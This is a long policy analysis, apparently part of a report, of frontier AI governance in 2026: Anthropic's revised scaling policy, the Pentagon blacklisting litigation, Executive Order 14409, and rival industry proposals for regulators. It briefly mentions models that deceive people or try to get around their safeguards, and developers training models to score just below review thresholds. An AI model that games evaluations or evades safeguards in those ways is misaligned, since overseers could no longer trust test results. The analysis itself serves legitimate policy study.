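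Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

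Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A pause works as a warning only if people believe there is something to fear, and he thought that with such ambiguous evidence most would see it as a false alarm. He also thought that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky's account of how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgement is more troubling. The company's leaders thought its models could well reach the next thresholds within two years, and a finding that one had done so would have forced a very damaging pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. Such pressure is still a serious problem for self-regulation in general, because the stricter a company's rule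 is, the more reason its staff have to find that it doesn't apply. Possible solutions include removing the penalty or having someone else judge the test results.

A pause by one company could also achieve more than is claimed. In the earlier two-firm example, one firm's careful testing reduced the expected number of accidents even though its rival stayed careless. A frontier developer that pauses also leaves one fewer set of weights to steal and one fewer model that could misbehave. Anthropic therefore has to show that leaving the frontier would do more harm than good. That may be true, but Anthropic has a strong interest in believing it.

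#### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the case against Anthropic, arguing that the company had broken promises other people relied on. In an earlier exchange, an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked someone who expressed doubt about when the company would pause, insisting that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits because people believed this. The critics say the promise never constrained Anthropic if the company could withdraw it once it became hard to keep.

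Not all of Anthropic's critics think it should have kept its word. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent one. They still wanted people to trust Anthropic less and discount its next promise. Karnofsky, for his part, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

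The critics are largely right about the pause. Anthropic never had to keep that promise, and dropped it only because it could see that it would have to. But the critics are wrong if they mean that the policy never constrained the company. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its models' biological risk was low, so it activated its ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky believes the company would not have built such robust filters without the policy, because the work needed people from many departments who had other priorities. Anthropic called the cost of those protections "reasonable", so the old promise worked in this case but was never tested at a higher cost.

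Williams and Freund were hostile to the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a commitment that the company would not keep. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

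### Was competition the cause?

Outside graders might have noticed if competition was eroding safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, asks independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies (xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) got a D or D−. A year earlier, Anthropic had received a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a D+.

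The three leaders' grades rose in the same year that critics saw the companies weakening their promises. This is only weak evidence that safety improved, because the indicators and the panel changed between editions. The experts also relied mainly on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a company can earn a better grade by describing its practices more fully. The December edition also came out before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

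Some of the changes to the frameworks came from better knowledge of the risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, and planned to deal with it through usage rules and monitoring instead. A researcher unconnected with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Anthropic decided in 2024 that early signs that a model could copy itself didn't warrant ASL-3 protections.

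All these corrections made it easier to release models, which is a reason for suspicion. But the companies also added rules. Anthropic created a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and later another for sabotage, and OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category.

Karnofsky mainly blames bad drafting. He wrote that the 2026 revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws, and that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor. Yet the main flaw he describes is that the policy could have made Anthropic stop alone while other companies carried on. A developer without rivals would lose time and revenue by pausing, but not its place at the frontier. The drafting explanation is therefore largely about competition too. The exception is security against the most capable states, which even a monopolist might have been unable to achieve.

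The political climate had also changed. Early in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that growth should come before safety. Breaking a promise made to the previous government now carried less risk. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These two causes are hard to separate, because rules that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

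The companies were already rivals when they wrote their first frameworks, and METR's original proposal for such policies recommended an exit in case less careful developers rushed ahead. By 2026, however, models were approaching the thresholds. Pausing would always have put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals, but until then no company had been close to having to pause. OpenAI also seems to have become more comfortable with competing. Its 2026 principles reversed its 2018 language on avoiding competition, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026).

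Every frontier developer has rivals, so these companies can't be compared with one that faces no competition. Anthropic's appendix offers a partial test. If the company gains a clear lead and still doesn't slow down when its safeguards fall short, competition is not the reason. In April 2026 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably ahead already, but Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is clear. Companies can also be cautious despite competition, as OpenAI was when it later delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

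### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders had hoped that competition could work in the other direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". If one company shows that a safeguard is workable and doesn't ruin its business, its rivals come under pressure to match it, and lawmakers can require it of everyone. Karnofsky found that officials were far more willing to mandate a practice developers already followed than one nobody had tried.

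There is decent evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced other companies and governments. Eleven other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did. In its 2023 document, OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to follow. Some companies also installed filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU turned the idea of a published framework into law. Anthropic was not the only influence, because METR had promoted the idea to developers, and governments had asked for such policies at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

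The practices that spread were ones a company could adopt without falling behind: written policies, tests, and filters on a narrow range of topics. Conditions for halting development also spread, but they didn't slow companies down while no model was close to meeting them, and reviewers later found that four companies had weakened or dropped theirs. Amodei still believes in a race to the top, but by September 2026 he thought that slowing all frontier development would take coordination between companies, some of it with government support.

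Companies can also copy each other in weakening their promises. Six months before OpenAI added its clause, Anthropic adopted a broader one that let it relax its commitments if rivals were careless, although both clauses resemble METR's original advice. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped that they would copy the reports as well. He expected that the pressure to make the reports good would depend on how worried the public was about AI.

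## Spring and summer 2026: Washington and the developers in dispute

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, who wanted the company to drop two more of its rules. The rules barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks targets without a person's approval. Anthropic kept both. Over the following months the government blacklisted the company, discussed working with it on a powerful new model, forced it to switch off its best models for 19 days, and set up a programme for examining frontier models early.

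### The Pentagon's demand and the sanctions

The two sides had worked together well until then. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Both restrictions had applied from the start, but the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed.

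In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

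At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

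Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

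Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that linked this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

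### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explained that the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
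| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | A list that also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

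In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that officials should have given Anthropic a hearing first and that the designation did not fit the statute. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

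The D.C. Circuit dealt only with the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An installed model may stay the same, but the military will need new versions, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, noting that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

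The judges disagreed about the motive, but both explanations may be partly right. Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term and a deadline, which suggests that the refusal set off the sanctions. But a ban on all trade with Anthropic went far beyond protecting military systems, and when he announced it he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He most likely went that far because he was angry at the public criticism.

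The majority's point about new versions is sound, but it applies to every AI supplier. During the argument Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic's refusal and the distrust that followed set it apart. Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat.

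The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation in April, citing an active military conflict. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, the company asked the full court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks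 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

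Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander in an emergency might have had to wait for a software company's permission. Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never tried to limit the use of Claude case by case.

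Anthropic argues that it may decide what to sell. It knows how its models fail, and a seller has good reason not to supply a product for a use it believes is unsafe. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, existing law is also a weak limit, because an agency could obey every statute and still use AI to monitor Americans on a scale that no legislature had considered. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, sided with the company in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

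"Veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions. It couldn't stop the Pentagon from using a different model either. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

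Both principles can be right, because each allows the Pentagon to refuse to buy a product with conditions and Anthropic to refuse to sell it without them. The hard question is what else the Pentagon may do. Other military contractors had built Claude into their own products, so ending one contract would not have removed it from the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable defence of a narrow exclusion from military systems, but not of banning contractors from all other business with Anthropic.

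Anthropic's contract gave it the final say over what it would sell, but not over what the military did with AI. Procurement law let the Pentagon make refusal expensive. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. A smaller developer might not be able to afford to refuse.

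### Mythos Preview and control of access

The government was soon discussing new work with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. If the people who maintain a browser or a bank's systems have it for several weeks before attackers have anything similar, they can repair many of the flaws it finds. This depends on choosing recipients who can make repairs and won't leak the model. The choice also matters commercially, because early access gives recipients a benefit that their competitors lack.

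Anthropic controlled that choice. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting outsiders use Mythos and later gave government partners access, but no law required it to get their approval. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. At about the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications and protects American military systems.

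Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because an agency might distrust a supplier and still need to learn what its model could do to American networks. Either way, Anthropic had something the government needed. In June Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff, even though the Pentagon was still excluding one of the few companies that made them.

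Anthropic lost control of access later in June, when the administration used the export controls described earlier, which shut down the company's frontier models for 19 days. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in Tech Policy Press that customers had learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier they depended on. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers for the first two weeks. By early August about 100 organisations had approval for early access to frontier models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

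In April, a developer decided who could use the most dangerous model at the time. By the end of June, officials were making similar decisions, although Congress had passed no new law. Export controls gave them power over a model already in use, and Anthropic's example gave other developers a reason to cooperate.

#### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had preferred disclosure laws while the risks were still unclear. In June 2026 he wrote that Mythos had demonstrated a specific danger to computer systems, which lawmakers could now target. He thought the model also proved that AI had become a tool of "global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not long after.

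Disclosure alone would not stop a developer from releasing a model like Mythos, so Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative plan alongside his essay. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, a practical concern for Anthropic because a government had recently used broad powers against it.

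Amodei has a commercial interest in binding rules because they would stop less careful companies from gaining an advantage over his. That interest is a reason to examine closely any rules his company drafts, but it doesn't weaken the argument about Mythos.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also changed policy in Washington. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces Executive Order 14409 to Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with others. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Taft reported that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May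 over concerns about American competitiveness. On 2 June, Trump privately signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days, after what The Next Web described as weeks of conflict inside the White House.

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main procedure has four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
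2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give partners access on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September. The order sets no minimum period between the partner and public releases, so the developer could then release the model to everyone on 2 October or wait until December. Partners could have anything from a day to several months to repair their systems.

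The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. If officials found a serious danger on the 29th day, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not let them require it. A White House spokeswoman called this a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

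The ban on licensing restricts what the order can do, but the government has other powers over developers. In the same month, the administration used export-control law to shut down Anthropic's models, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer had to consider what might happen if it didn't. TechTarget questioned whether the review would be voluntary for companies seeking federal contracts. De Mooy thought developers had probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

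The NSA is a sensible choice to judge hacking skills, because it knows more than most agencies about how attackers break into systems. But it also breaks into foreign systems and was reportedly already using Mythos. It therefore has its own interest in getting powerful models early and keeping them from others. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

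The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Government systems holding sensitive details about many models would also be attractive targets for thieves. The order gave agencies no new money.

#### The secret framework

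Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. The tests may draw on flaws and attack methods that only the NSA knows. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it. Companies also have to hand over trade secrets, and they may be more candid if they trust officials not to publish what they learn. The American nuclear industry defends the secrecy of INPO's inspections on similar grounds.

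But these are mainly reasons to keep the tests and their detailed results secret. They don't justify hiding which types of ability trigger a review, how long it can last or what officials may decide at the end. De Mooy pointed to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that trigger those controls while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She wanted the same for AI, along with written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what results.

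De Mooy also proposed that a developer should be free to release its model when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This would prevent officials from delaying a product indefinitely by saying nothing, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. That risk is acceptable only if the law allows a quick and clearly justified extension, and no American statute yet provided one designed for frontier models.

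Secrecy also affects who can influence the rules. Industry officials had argued over the review period before Trump signed the order, which instructed agencies to work with developers on the framework. A company involved in that work could prepare for a review and object to terms it disliked, but a start-up, a university laboratory or a hospital waiting for early access could do neither, because it would not know the terms.

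## June to September 2026: rival plans for an authority

While federal officials were designing a review process in secret, the largest developers published their own plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred a version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum resembling the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. In August Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued against holding models back for a fixed review.

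Most of these companies therefore accept outside testing in some form. They disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

### A government agency that could block models

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial test exempts small developers. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it suggests a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

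A covered developer would have to test its models for four risks:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three.

The developer would publish a safety framework, system cards and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of each risk.

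Anthropic leaves lawmakers to choose how the government should block or deter dangerous models. In its main suggestion, an agency could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

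The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Separate penalties for failing to test or report would be higher for repeat violations and for companies with more worldwide revenue, whereas California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation.

Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require it to ask a court for any remedy. In an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also let it act only on the four violations, not on its own judgement of a model's risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court review.

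Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it carries passengers, but the framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a model is released, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a release, but the framework as written mostly lets it reverse a release or block the next one.

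The limit on the agency's judgement also means that the agency could do nothing if its own scientists thought a model dangerous but a qualified evaluator with enough time had called it safe. This protects developers from a hostile administration, but makes the choice of evaluator extremely important.

Microsoft had asked for a stricter system in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a new regulator would license the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" for disconnecting a system that misbehaved. Licensing keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas Anthropic's plan allows the model on the market until the regulator objects.

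### An industry-funded body under federal supervision

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Developers would fund this private body, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries, obtain security clearances for its staff and revise its standards faster than a normal agency. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions.

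Any company with a frontier model would become a member. Google would start with California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and soon replace it with one based on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Until the FARO had technical standards of its own, the system would work like this:

1. Each developer publishes its own safety framework and follows it.
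2. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, it attests to the FARO that it followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
3. Once a year an outside auditor checks whether it kept to the framework.
4. The company gets a chance to address the auditor's findings and offer a plan for changes before the report is final.
5. The auditor sends the final report to the FARO in confidence.

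Later, auditors could examine the models themselves. Starting with procedures is reasonable while nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model is safe enough. But in the first stage a developer with a lax framework would pass, as it would under the state laws, and the public would not see the audit. Auditors in other fields also let companies respond to a draft. Google doesn't say whether the final report would still record the problems that the company has fixed. If it didn't, the FARO would not learn how often a developer broke its own rules.

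Hassabis works for the same parent company but asked for more. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), he proposed a standards body that would test models itself, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market.

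The body would test models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most board members to be independent and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

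Hassabis's plan was popular with his rivals. Altman and Elon Musk praised it, and Fortune (2026) counted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. Their support is easy to understand, since the first stage doesn't require anyone to do anything. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory, and a private body could not bar a model from the American market unless a law gave it that power.

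### Government testing without a veto

OpenAI would have CAISI, which already exists, do the testing, but without the power to block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, dated 2 June, proposes that Congress first make CAISI permanent and give it money, freedom to hire quickly and access to classified computers. Compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do them well.

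CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI would also certify private assessors to periodically check the developer's security, the powerful models it uses internally and its progress towards AI that improves itself. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model without a recognised evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, although a model could still qualify after a worrying evaluation.

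Putting CAISI in charge also keeps the power away from the NSA, which Executive Order 14409 does not do. Mowshowitz, usually a tough critic of OpenAI, strongly agreed with that choice in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Until Congress acts, OpenAI would rely on the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He wants the laws to share three elements: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these and would leave highly technical reviews and national-security decisions to federal experts.

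State laws would thus be a temporary step towards a federal law that replaces them. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports overriding state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the functions that Congress expressly took over. A federal law like the one OpenAI proposes, with no power to block a model, would not meet Anthropic's condition.

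Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg dated 10 August, proposes early government access to new models instead of a formal review. Developers would share partly trained versions, known as checkpoints, and lend technical staff to help officials repair weaknesses in critical systems. Zuckerberg objects to "a rigid process and review timeline" because he thinks the United States could lose its lead through a delay of even a month. He concedes that taking more time may be safer when the lead is longer.

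Early access would give defenders a head start without delaying anyone else. But it would be a poor test of the finished product, because a model can gain abilities late in training and developers add many of its safeguards afterwards. Officials testing a checkpoint therefore could not learn how well the released version resists misuse.

Meta would let its board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should make release decisions alone, and encouraged other companies to do the same. The arrangement takes some authority from management, but Meta is, in his words, "a founder-controlled company", and directors who depend on the founder's votes for their seats are a weak check on him.

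### The plans side by side

The table gives each plan's answer to five questions. Pielemeier and colleagues' summary of Microsoft's plan does not cover payment or appeals.

| Plan | Who writes the standard? | Who tests? | Who pays? | Who can stop a release? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Each developer writes its framework; an agency can add guidance | The developer and an outside evaluator, perhaps a public one | Developers for their own tests; public or pooled money suggested for evaluators | An agency, directly or through a court, after a listed violation | The developer, in a fast court review |
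| Google, June 2026 | Each developer at first, then the FARO | The developer; auditors check procedures first and perhaps models later | Industry | Not stated | Not stated, but a company can respond before an audit is final |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Congress sets duties; CAISI develops standards | The developer, CAISI and certified assessors | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire auditors | Only the developer | CAISI makes no binding decision to appeal against |
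| Hassabis, July 2026 | The standards body | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails can't enter the US market | Not stated |
| Meta, August 2026 | The company, with its board's approval | The company; government can examine checkpoints | Not stated | The company, presumably through its board | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Presumably the new regulator | Outside testers, as part of licensing | – | The new regulator | – |

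### A dispute over biological risk

Suppose a developer plans to launch a finished model in two weeks. It considers the model's biological risk acceptable because filters stop almost all dangerous requests. A qualified outside evaluator with full access disagrees, concluding that an amateur could get around the filters and obtain enough help to make a weapon that might kill thousands.

Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would publish its disagreement, and its finding would count as the fourth violation once the model was in use. The agency could fine the developer, stop its next covered model or, in an extreme enough case, restrict the current one. If lawmakers had chosen the court option, the agency would have to sue, though it could seek a temporary order to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The developer could contest the finding in court, but it would gain little by calling its own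 evaluator incompetent, because using an unqualified evaluator is also a violation. It is unclear what the agency could do under the plan in the two weeks before launch, when it would know of the danger but the model would not yet be deployed.

In the first stage of Google's plan, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework and then launch. It would not need to consult the evaluator unless the framework required it. A year-end audit might correctly find that the company had followed every procedure. National-security agencies might have seen the model early and reached the same conclusion as the evaluator, but Google proposes no new power for them to act on it. Google also does not say whether the FARO could reject the developer's attestation.

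During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could launch. During the compulsory stage, the launch would depend on the standards body's own test, and the evaluator's finding would matter only if the body took it into account. A model that failed could not enter the American market. Hassabis mentions no way to challenge a result, though a developer facing the loss of that market would want one.

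Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISI were the evaluator, the developer would have to publish the finding and explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It could then release the model. If the evaluator were a certified private assessor, it would report to CAISI, which could advise policymakers. The blueprint also says that companies should face consequences for failing to meet safety obligations, so someone might later argue that the filters were inadequate, but it doesn't say who would judge that. Pielemeier and colleagues, working from other OpenAI documents, report that the company has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but the blueprint rules out that power.

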